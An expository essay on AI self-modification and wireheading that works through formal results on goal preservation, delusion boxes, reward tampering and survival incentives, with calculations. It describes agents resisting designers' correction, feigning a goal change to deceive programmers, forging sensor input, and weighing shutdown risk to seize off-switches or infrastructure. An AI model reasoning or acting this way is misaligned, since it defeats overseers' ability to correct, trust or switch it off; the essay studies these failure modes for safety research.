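The margin by which the realistic program refuses the edit depends on how much weight it gives to future steps. With a discount factor of 0.1, honest play is worth about 0.556. Making a good move and the edit together is worth about 0.506, with 0.5 from the current step and about 0.006 from everything afterwards. The program still refuses, but by a margin of 0.05, compared with 4.05 at a discount factor of 0.9.

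### The theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 14) that a policy that installs "return 1" at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent. No utility function in the model returns more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This policy gets exactly that amount. The equivalent result holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts what its edited self will do.

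Only a hedonistic agent would compare the available utility functions and choose the one that is easiest to satisfy, though people sometimes suppose that any agent with complete access to its own code would do so. A hedonistic agent plans by adding up whatever numbers its future utility function will return, so it has a reason to trade a chess function that returns 0.5 for "return 1". After the edit, it may care only about surviving to keep receiving those numbers. Other agents have no such reason to switch, because the two functions' outputs aren't amounts of the same thing.

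Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the successor they install at one step. The agent uses its present policy to predict its later actions, so it predicts the same actions in both cases, and its present utility function doesn't take edits into account. The two value calculations are therefore identical. Such an agent has no incentive to change itself, but it can still do so by accident, for example by damaging its own circuitry. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents built on the assumption that actions affect only the outside world.

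The positive result, Theorem 16, is that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. The proof shows, one step at a time, that an optimal policy installs only optimal successors. Suppose an optimal policy installed a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. It could have taken the same action in the world and installed the initial policy instead, which would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. Every observation in the model has a probability above zero, so expected utility would be strictly higher. The policy that installed the successor was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

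Theorem 16 improves on Hibbard's result, which shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Other policies that the agent rates equally highly might still modify it, which is why Hibbard needed the rule about strict improvement. As Everitt and colleagues point out, his statement holds even for ignorant agents. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties. The agent may still make changes, such as switching to a program that behaves in essentially the same way but needs less computing time.

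Everitt and colleagues concede that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function almost by definition, since this is what its value function measures. The theorem is still useful because it shows that Omohundro's argument requires the agent to anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and to judge the future by its current utility function. An agent can be very intelligent and meet only one of these conditions.

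Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the argument for another reason. They deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by then it no longer has that goal. So, they argue, the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

But typing the command is an action, and the chess program decides whether to type it while it still has the old goal. At that moment the realistic program values the edit at 0.5 and honest play at 5. An agent that chooses this way won't drop its goal, even if dropping it isn't irrational. The objection has more force against the claim that every rational agent must choose this way, because the hedonistic program doesn't, and it makes no mistake in its own calculation.

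### Tampering, correction and imperfect agents

A realistic agent keeps its utility function but can still corrupt the function's input. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that their result doesn't stop the chess program from modifying the chessboard program to give a high reward without a win. The chess program's present utility function scores rewards, so it would assign 10 to a reward fixed at 1 for every step and 5 to honest play. The program would therefore make the board send it a 1 every turn, even though it would not replace its own utility function with "return 1".

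The theorem also covers only the path that the agent actually takes. A realistic agent could switch to a policy that would play terribly after a move the agent will never make. In the model, this doesn't reduce the agent's expected utility, because the situation never comes up. In a physical machine, a hardware fault could produce a situation that the machine had ruled out, and the theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour there.

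More seriously, a realistic agent will resist correction by its designers. Suppose the chess program's owners decide that it should let beginners win, and the corrected program would average 0.2 per step by the present utility function. The program values the correction at 2 and carrying on at 5, so it would accept any loss of utility below 3 to prevent the correction. It used the same calculation to refuse "return 1", and that calculation has no term for whether the designers want the new goal.

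Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, write that if people make a mistake when they specify an AI system's goal, the system may have an incentive to deceive or manipulate them so that they don't change it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adds that the problem is worse for an agent that is supposed to learn its values while it works, because its current values strongly influence its actions and so give it many chances to interfere with the learning. Everitt and colleagues likewise expect a realistic agent to turn itself into one that doesn't learn if learning would change its initial utility function. It may also stop exploring its surroundings, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

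Designers could try to give the agent a goal that accepts updates, but then they have to avoid creating an agent that seeks updates for its own benefit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a test for this. It caps the value of a future in which the goal has changed at the value of the same future with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are best, the agent stood to gain from the goal change, and the goal encourages tampering. The paper also defines a stricter property, under which any new agents that the goal encourages the agent to build must accept updates too. Without it, an agent that accepts correction could build a successor that doesn't.

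The remaining limit is that the theorem assumes a perfect agent. Let L₀ be the loss, measured by the original utility function, from having the initial policy in charge instead of the best one. A loss caused by the successor arrives one step later, so it is discounted to γ times its size when the initial policy is evaluated. The successor's expected loss can therefore be as large as L₀/γ, and after k steps the bound is L₀/γᵏ. If L₀ is zero, all later losses are zero too, as in Theorem 16. But if the chess program's initial policy falls short by 0.1 out of 5, the bound passes 1 after 22 steps and 5 after 38, where it guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, and many imperfect agents would do better.

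Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that the result of Everitt and colleagues fails for imperfect agents. These are agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have values slightly different from human ones, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. Self-modification may make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that starts with the right goals may gradually lose them. Every real system is imperfect in at least one of these ways. Theorem 16 is therefore better evidence that a capable agent wouldn't deliberately install "return 1" than that its goal would survive thousands of small edits, because installing "return 1" would make the agent lose nearly everything it currently values.

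### Corrupting beliefs as a change of policy

Everitt and colleagues model changes to an agent's policy and utility function, but not to its beliefs. Their result still seems to cover the paperclip machine that could write a false number into its count, though this is an inference from their model that they don't prove.

The inference relies on the fact that an agent's beliefs affect the world through its actions. A machine that believes it has a billion clips may stop ordering wire or turn off the press. By writing the false number into its memory, the machine in effect installs a policy of acting like a machine with a billion clips. The model lets an agent switch to any policy that has a name, such as the text of a program. A realistic machine would use its present beliefs to predict what the new policy would do and its present utility function to score the result. By Theorem 16, it wouldn't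 install a policy that made worse choices. Everitt and colleagues similarly count a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock as having modified itself, because its future policy is different.

The inference holds only if the utility function doesn't score the belief itself. Everitt and colleagues assume that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on the agent's record of its own modifications. A goal about the estimate breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to a machine that maximises its count. A machine with a goal about clips in the tray could still erase a memory it will never need, since that wouldn't make its later actions worse.

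### Changing the goal to win cooperation

Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. Both assumptions exclude Omohundro's revenge case, in which an opponent inspects the agent's utility function and acts differently because of it.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this case with a story about a paperclip maximiser of roughly human-level intelligence. Its programmers are afraid that it will eventually turn them into paperclips, and they ask what it can do to reassure them. It could promise to look after their welfare, but its later self would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight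 to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. The change is an improvement by its original utility function because the maximiser expects to make more paperclips this way.

Changing the goal could score higher under the original utility function, as an invented example shows. Suppose that if the machine keeps its goal, it will make 1,000,000 clips if the programmers leave it running, but there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off. If it changes its goal, it will make only 400,000 clips if left running, because it will spend much of its effort on the programmers, but the chance that they switch it off falls to 10%.

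EU(keep the goal) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000

EU(change the goal) = 0.9 × 400,000 = 360,000

The machine would do better still if it could pretend to change its goal without being caught. Suppose the programmers always switch it off if they detect the pretence and always leave it running otherwise. Pretending is then worth more than a real change if the machine has more than a 36% chance of fooling them. The machine in the story also considers pretending, but decides that the risk of detection is too high at its current level of intelligence. A more capable machine, or one with less careful programmers, might decide otherwise.

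Miller and colleagues say that an agent will want to change its utility function if it expects the change to lead to better results as judged by the old function. This usually requires that the agent cares how other agents will treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function. A machine that quickly became by far the most powerful agent would have little reason to make such a change.

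An agent's best plan, judged by its current utility function, can include replacing that function. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a villain threatens to shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it changes its utility function. The villain has a scanner that reads utility functions, so the agent can't get the same benefit by keeping its old goal and acting as if it had the new one.

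The same rule could even lead a paperclip maximiser to install "return 1". Suppose someone who can check its code threatens to melt down a million existing clips unless the machine makes the edit, and the machine expects to make fewer than a million more if it refuses. Its present utility function favours the edit, because the edit would save more clips than it would stop the machine from making. The machine would not be wireheading, since the higher score it would receive afterwards does not affect its decision.

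Miller and colleagues also give some stranger examples. In one, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 will probably get its $80, but two such agents would both get nothing. In another, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then manufacture green paperclips to hurt it, but this would help it by the standard of its original utility function, which counts paperclips of any colour.

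An agent that changes its goal for a good reason may still lose control of later changes to it. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. To make it binding, both adopt a utility function that weights the two products equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared function, the extra thumbtacks from peace are worth more than all the paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser chose each change using the utility function it had at the time, and it now works to eliminate paperclips.

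The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by adding a clause to the shared utility function that forbade any later change that was bad by its original function. An agent with perfect foresight would have considered this. But the clause could also make the alliance harder to form, because the thumbtack maximiser has less reason to trust a partner whose old goal still controls which changes it will accept.

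## Agents that value what they observe

The utility function an agent protects may be easy to satisfy. The realistic chess program, for example, would keep its utility function and fix its reward at 1. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies what happens when such agents can control their own inputs.

They based their agents on AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that Hutter (2012) writes as a one-line formula in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can work out its choices exactly, so researchers mainly use it to reason about what an agent would do if computing power were no obstacle.

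### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's environment into two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about, and the delusion box sits between it and the agent. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The agent sends an action made up of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation.
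3. The box runs the agent's program on that observation, and the agent receives whatever comes out.

At first the box runs a program that changes nothing. The agent doesn't know at the start that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box by exploring. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as confident of the box's existence as their arguments require, and that the inner environment can't access the box's program.

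In the paperclip factory, the box could be a small computer spliced into the camera cable. The machine can set this computer to pass the pictures through or to replace them with a stored picture of a full tray, and it can run or stop the press in the same step.

The box stands for any access a real agent might have to its own instruments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a button that AIXI's programmers press whenever it does something they like. AIXI would use its intelligence to take control of the button instead of working out what the programmers want.

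### Four agents

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different utility functions and weight future steps differently.

| Agent | What it scores | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The reward that arrives with each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Whether its observations meet a fixed condition | Yes, if forging them is quicker |
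| Prediction-seeker | Whether it predicted the next observation correctly | Yes, to make observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | How improbable its history was beforehand | Not consistently |

The reward maximiser receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and gives equal weight to every step up to a fixed horizon. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. If it programs the box to report 1, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't:

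V(box) ≥ P × 1

If it works honestly, it gets r in a world with a box. For a world without one, Ring and Orseau allow it the full reward of 1, which is the most favourable assumption for honest work:

V(honest) ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P > P × r + 1 − P

which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 per step on average, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that does well honestly has less to gain from the box, so it has to be surer that the box is there before it abandons honest work. Once it is certain, it abandons honest work for any r below 1.

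The agent may well switch earlier. If honest work earns r whether or not there is a box, the choice is between P and r, so the threshold falls to 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. An agent that can try the box for one step risks even less. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent with two conflicting models: one predicts that seizing control of its reward would increase that reward, and the other predicts that it would only displease the operators. An agent that averages over its models would benefit from experimenting to find out which is right. The paper proposes a pessimistic agent instead, which judges a plan by the least favourable of the models it finds plausible. This agent would leave its reward alone as long as it found the second model plausible.

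The reward maximiser can use the box without changing its goal, unlike the hedonistic chess program that installs "return 1". Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine would offer no protection. This design lets a program rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, and using the box is useful by the agent's own utility function.

The goal-seeker gets a utility of 1 when its observations meet some condition, which can happen only once. It halves the value of success for every step it has to wait. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition takes 10 steps, and the honest way of producing one takes 14. Forging the sequence is worth P × 2⁻¹⁰ and honest work is worth 2⁻¹⁴, so the agent forges if

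P > 2⁻¹⁴ / 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻⁴ = 1/16

The agent takes the shortcut even if it thinks there is a 93% chance that the box doesn't exist. Forging the observations can't take longer than honest work, because the box could output the same observations that honest work would produce.

The threshold is this low because the agent is so impatient. If it reduced the value of success by only 1% per step, saving four steps would matter much less, and P would have to exceed 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. That figure still assumes that a failed forgery ruins the honest attempt, and the agent would need less confidence if it could go back to work afterwards.

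The prediction-seeker gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complicated world, it makes many errors before it learns the rules. If it initially gives the true environment a probability of 1/1,024, it can expect to make about 10 errors, since each error rules out environments that hold roughly half of the remaining probability. Learning only that the environment has some kind of delusion box takes about three errors if all such environments together start with a probability of 1/8. Once the agent thinks a box is more likely than not, it programs the box to output something trivial, such as a black picture at every step, and never makes another error.

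The knowledge-seeker has nearly the opposite aim. At some fixed point in the future, it wants to have a history that it would have thought improbable at the start, because such a history rules out many possible environments. The box is little use for this because the agent wrote its program. The box's output is therefore consistent with every environment that contains a box, and it can't reduce the probability of the history below 1/8. Observations from the inner environment can reduce that probability towards 1/1,024. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box, but they don't rule out occasional use.

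According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, this conclusion may hold only if the box cannot produce random observations. A box that rolled dice could give the knowledge-seeker an extremely improbable history without giving it any information about the world.

Aslanides (2016) tested simplified relatives of AIXI in a trap of this kind for his thesis, *AIXIjs*. He put a tile that emits random observations next to the starting point of a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. Two knowledge-seeking agents that valued improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third valued how much an observation changed its beliefs about which environment it was in. The noise changed none of those beliefs, so this agent ignored the tile and explored normally.

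The difference also appeared in mazes without the trap, where the only noise came from a dispenser that gave a reward at random three-quarters of the time. With the more flexible of the two world models that Aslanides tried, the agent that valued changes in its beliefs visited an average of 98.8% of the maze in 200 steps, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the other two agents. So the knowledge-seeker's resistance to the box is fragile if its utility function measures surprise instead of what it learns.

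Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, since it alone behaves as its designers intended. But somebody who wants paperclips can't use an agent that only wants to learn. Hibbard similarly objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the knowledge-seeker has a very specialised utility function, and he looks for a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different purposes.

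### From argument to demonstration

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard agrees that the arguments, although written formally, are not complete proofs. For example, the argument about the knowledge-seeker concerns a version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect, but do not prove, that a version that has to learn the environment would behave similarly.

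Another gap is that an agent might never find the box. Aslanides gave an agent the initial belief that the squares next to it were probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step for ever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting, so it sat in its corner for the whole simulation and never learned that the maze had no traps. A reward maximiser that believed it was similarly dangerous to touch its own wiring could keep doing its intended task for the same reason.

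Aslanides also built a maze in which an agent could wirehead. The agent starts by searching for a dispenser that gives reward. The maze also contains a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every observation comes with a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the software can safely handle. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches normally until the tile is within six steps, then goes straight to it. Afterwards every action brings the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

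The choice is easy because the number is so large. In his standard maze, the dispenser gives 100 points three-quarters of the time, so six steps on it yield about 450 points on average. A single reward of 10¹⁶ would have a higher expected value even if the agent thought the tile had only a one in 20 trillion chance of working. Ring and Orseau's thresholds are much higher because their rewards can't exceed 1.

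The demonstration confirms that a planner built on the reward formula behaves as the formula implies, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would discover such an opportunity by itself. The agent headed for the tile as soon as the tile came within range, so its model must already have included the tile's effect.

### Pictures of paperclips

Suppose a programmer gives the paperclip machine the goal "the camera shows 1,000 paperclips in the tray". The goal function's only input is a picture, so the machine is a goal-seeker of the kind that uses the box, even though its goal mentions paperclips and a tray. If one forged picture is enough and honest production takes 14 steps, a machine that discounts delay as steeply as Ring and Orseau's would try the forgery at any probability of success above 2⁻¹³, or one in 8,192.

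A programmer who rewards the machine for every clip in the picture gets the same result. Suppose a full picture scores 1 and a machine that doesn't use the box averages 0.1, because the tray is usually almost empty. By the formula for the reward maximiser, the machine will use the box once it assigns a 53% probability to the box existing.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. They also count virtual reality as a real example of this behaviour in people, who build the devices partly to convince their brains that they are somewhere more interesting.

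A machine scored on pictures doesn't have to deceive itself to use the delusion box, despite the box's name. It can know that the tray is empty and the picture is fake, and still use the box, because its score depends only on the picture. A machine that scores its own estimate would have to deceive itself.

Adding instruments wouldn't change what the machine is maximising. Readings from a second camera and a set of scales are observations too, and in Ring and Orseau's model the box can rewrite all of them. In a real factory, extra instruments might still help by making forgery slower. If forgery took 13 steps instead of 10 in the 14-step example, the threshold would rise from 1/16 to 1/2. But the owner would then be relying on the difficulty of forgery, which a more capable machine might overcome.

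### From reward to survival

Hutter thinks a robot with AIXI for a brain would probably not take drugs, by which he means interfere with its reward system, because it would soon die and so receive little reward in the long run. He refers readers to Ring and Orseau for a different view.

A reward maximiser with a delusion box can avoid the early death that Hutter expected, although his answer does fit a human addict who stops eating. The box's program only has to replace the reward, so the agent can fix its reward at 1 and still receive accurate information about everything else. It also keeps its ability to reason and can go on acting in the inner environment while the box runs.

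To find out what such an agent would do, Ring and Orseau made a second model in which the agent can in effect die. The agent's code is now stored in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. Each action now has a third part, the code the agent proposes to run next, but the environment determines which code actually runs. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

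They then argue that the best possible reward maximiser behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent. The argument covers a special case with these assumptions:

- The code can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The box can change the reward while the agent still receives all the information from the inner environment, including its true reward.
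- The agent already knows how its environment works.

The agent sets its reward to 1 while its original code survives, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton replaces that code. The two agents therefore have the same utility function, and because they also look equally far ahead, they make the same choices. The designers' task no longer influences the reward maximiser's choices, except where the task affects its survival.

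Ring and Orseau believe that the result applies more generally "under reasonable circumstances", but it depends heavily on the simpleton getting 0. Suppose the replacement code left the box alone, and the box kept reporting 1. The original agent would then expect the same reward whether or not anyone replaced it, so it would have a reason to protect the box but not to resist replacement. The argument therefore supports a slightly different conclusion, that a wireheaded agent tries to preserve whatever its future reward depends on, which will often include itself.

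The other agents have a harder time once they can die. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace their real observations with false ones, so they can't watch for danger while they use the box. Ring and Orseau expect that the goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then start falsifying its observations. If pursuing its goal without the box is dangerous, it may prefer the box. The paperclip machine that is rewarded for pictures would face this problem too, unless it had a microphone or some other sensor that its utility function ignored.

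An agent that only wants to survive can avoid exploring and settle into a very simple routine. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. After enough of these deletions, the agent never tries that action again, so it would never find out if the environment later became safe.

### Would a wireheaded machine defend itself?

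One participant in *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the brain-inspired AI company Numenta, argues that an AI able to modify its own brain would addict itself to some easy reward and then be "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict". If so, wireheading would almost be a safety feature, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to incapacitate itself.

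Another participant replies that whether this is true depends on how reward works in the machine. A flood of pleasure stops people from thinking clearly. If the same happens to the machine, somebody can turn it off. But if its thinking is unaffected, it could plan to keep its reward, and one obvious step would be to take control of its off-switch. The reward maximiser in Ring and Orseau's model is of this second kind, because the number in its reward channel doesn't affect its ability to plan.

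An experiment by Metoyer gives little support to the idea that wireheaded machines are harmless. When his agents could reset their artificial needs directly, only 2 of 80 training runs solved a puzzle with a key and a door, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset action, and the agents with that action kept acting almost at random. Metoyer calculates that solving the puzzle would have earned more reward than any way of failing, so these agents had failed to learn the more rewarding behaviour. Nothing in the puzzle threatened the reset action either, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would defend it.

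People who expect a wireheaded machine to defend itself disagree about how far it would go. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* suggests that successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that advanced agents that learn from reward pose a similar danger.

On the Numenta forum, a third participant considers this overkill. Addicts mostly protect their habit by hiding it, and don't usually imprison their families. A machine could hide too, or threaten anyone who approached the switch until people left it alone. The reply is that a tireless maximiser would deal with the switch and then consider power cuts, nuclear war and dangers it hadn't thought of. A chess player who is already winning still takes a pawn if this raises her chance of victory from 99.999% to 99.9991%.

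*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, describes the same reasoning in an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always do a little better by becoming more certain that there are ten. The post also notes that an agent with a short time horizon should value long-term investments less.

A small calculation shows how much the time horizon and the danger matter. Suppose the box gives the machine a reward of 1 at every step, and the machine discounts each later step by a further factor γ. After each step there is a probability q that somebody switches it off. If it sits still, it expects a total of

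V(still) = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

Alternatively, the machine can try to make itself safe. Say the attempt has a probability f of getting it switched off at once, and otherwise reduces q to zero for good. The machine can keep the box running while it acts, so the attempt has no other cost:

V(defend) = (1 − f) / (1 − γ)

Defending is better if

f < γq / (1 − γ + γq)

| Discount factor γ | Risk of interruption per step q | Value of sitting still | Value if already safe | Largest risk f worth taking |
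|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.98 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91.0 | 1,000 | 90.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 99.0 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.01% | 909 | 1,000 | 9.1% |

With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the machine gives little weight to anything beyond the next few steps, so it will take almost no risk to prevent an interruption that probably won't come in that time. With γ at 0.999, it will accept a 90% chance of immediate shutdown for a 10% chance of lasting safety. The largest risk of shutdown it will accept is about 50% when the chance of interruption per step roughly equals the discount per step, 1 − γ.

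So a wireheaded machine would be inert if it was very impatient, already safe, likely to fail at any attempt to defend itself, or unable to plan far enough ahead. An agent that plans six steps ahead, like the one in Aslanides's maze, sees no benefit in a defence that takes seven steps to build. But impatience alone doesn't guarantee that the machine is harmless. If building a defence gives up no reward and carries no risk, even the machine with a discount factor of 0.5 does slightly better by building it.

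The same numbers help determine whether the machine would go on to seize all infrastructure. Suppose its discount factor is 0.99 and it has reduced its risk from 1% to 0.01% per step by hiding. Before hiding, it would have accepted a risk of up to about 50% to make itself completely safe. Now it would accept at most 1%, and trying to take over a country's power grid would presumably be more dangerous than that. A far more patient machine, with a discount factor of 0.999999, would still accept a 99% risk. The chess player's reasoning therefore holds for a machine that can improve its position at almost no risk, or that cares nearly as much about the distant future as about the present.

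The q in this calculation is the machine's own estimate, which could be wrong. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death as the point where it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. The paper proves that the longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimate of the risk of death falls to zero, even if the true risk stays the same. This happens because AIXI learns only from what it observes, and it can never observe its own death.

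Suppose an agent begins with even odds between a safe world and one that has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. It estimates its risk of dying at each step at 5%. After surviving 20 steps it puts the risk at about 1.1%, and after 50 steps at about 0.05%. If it lives in the dangerous world, it will make far too little effort to protect itself. However, the theorem covers only the actions that AIXI takes. AIXI may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

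Martin and colleagues also find that whether the agent seeks or avoids death depends on the range of rewards the designers choose. In most models, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan loses the same amount. In AIXI's model, death always counts as 0, so it is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best if they run from −1 to 0. An agent that knows its environment and can get only negative rewards will take any action that is certain to kill it.

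They suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard. A delusion box would weaken the tripwire, because an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 could use the box to fix its reward at 0, the value it assigns to death. It would then have no reason to destroy itself, but it would also have no reason to resist being switched off.

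## Defining a goal about the world from observations

A machine rewarded for pictures of paperclips will forge the pictures, but its camera provides only pictures. A designer who wants the machine to care about the paperclips themselves has to construct that goal from what it sees, does and infers. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes two options for a paperclip maximiser's utility function, which could take as input either the agent's observations or its own estimate of the state of the world.

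### Scoring the whole history

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this isn't what people want. His alternative is the observation-utility maximiser. It takes in the complete record of its actions and observations, and its designer gives it a fixed utility function U over such records. For each action, it predicts the possible complete histories h and computes

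V(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × U(h)

The agent applies its own function U to the predicted history, so it doesn't need a number from outside. If the factory's owner also sends points, the agent could hijack the channel to report a million points, but that would only change entries in the history that U can ignore.

U can also depend on the machine's actions, which the goal-seeker's condition could not. Suppose the machine can either run the press, after which the camera will show 110 clips, or tape a photograph over the lens, after which the camera will show 1,000. If U depends only on the last picture, taping scores 1,000 and running the press scores 110. If U also excludes pictures taken after the taping, taping scores 0 and running the press still scores 110.

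But the designer has to anticipate the tape. The machine might also pay a visitor to hang the photograph, or leave it where a draught will blow it onto the lens, and U would need a clause for each trick. The agent's form doesn't prevent these tricks, because Dewey shows that any agent can take this form if U is 1 when every action in the history is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

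In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result for their grid world with fake diamonds. If some fixed routine reliably does the task, then some reward function over histories removes the incentive to forge observations. In the grid, that function gives reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step right and then stops. They concede that a designer who knew this routine would usually find it easier to program it directly.

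### Finding the named thing in a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes adding a step between the agent's history and its score. The agent learns a model of its environment, finds in that model the thing its designer named, and scores that. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he infers that they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from this mental picture.

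To choose a model, the agent looks for the program q that best combines a good fit with a short length, by maximising P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q). It then scores a history with

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

The sum runs over z, the possible histories of the model's hidden variables. For the paperclip machine, z would include the number of clips in the tray at each step. The agent starts with a training utility function that makes it learn about its surroundings and switches to the utility function defined by this sum when its model is good enough.

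Hibbard's worked example is a world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v, which change at every step:

- r takes the value that s had one step earlier.
- v takes the value that r had one step earlier.
- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true one step earlier, and otherwise false. This rule is 99% reliable, and the other 1% of the time s gets the opposite value.

The agent has two readings, one showing s and the other v, but none for r. At each step it guesses the value of r and scores 1 if the guess is correct. It also has an override switch. While the switch is on, both readings show whatever the agent chooses, so the switch works as a simple delusion box.

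The designer can't refer to r by name, because the agent hasn't learned its model yet. The utility function therefore describes r as the environment variable that doesn't appear in either reading. The agent can discover that such a variable exists because the readings usually run through a cycle of seven pairs of values. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to record the position in a seven-step cycle. If the agent turns the override on for a few steps and then off, the readings usually resume the cycle at the point they would have reached without the override, so something other than the readings must have stored the position while the override was on.

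Hibbard argues that, with enough training, the agent is very likely to learn the true rules, because they are the shortest rules that fit its observations. He checked this with a small program that tried 1,458 combinations of similarly short rules and starting values. Only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

His Proposition 3 says that this agent will not use the override. Since r always equals the previous value of s, an agent that watches s can guess correctly every time. With the override on, it has to calculate r from the last values it saw, and the occasional errors in s make the calculation less and less reliable. Working through the rules gives these chances of a correct guess:

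| Step after the override goes on | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 200 | 55% |

In the long run, the agent would do no better than tossing a coin. The false readings bring no benefit, because the agent scores its guess against r, not the readings.

Hibbard thinks this is the general reason agents with model-based utility functions won't delude themselves. They need accurate estimates of the world to score well, so they keep observing it. He adds that this reason doesn't hold in a deterministic world. If the rule for s were 100% reliable, an agent that worked out the state once could predict r from then on, and every row of the table would be 100%.

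The agent would then be indifferent to the override and might use it for any small side benefit. A paperclip machine that could predict its tray perfectly might turn off the camera to save electricity, but it would go on making clips. An agent that needs information has a reason to keep its senses working, but forgery is pointless either way, because the score depends on r. The indifference would be dangerous mainly if the machine wrongly believed its world was fully predictable, since it would no longer see the evidence of its mistake.

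The margin can also be small when the world is unpredictable. If the agent turns the override on for a single step, it loses only 0.01, in the guess it makes one step later.

### When the goal attaches to the display

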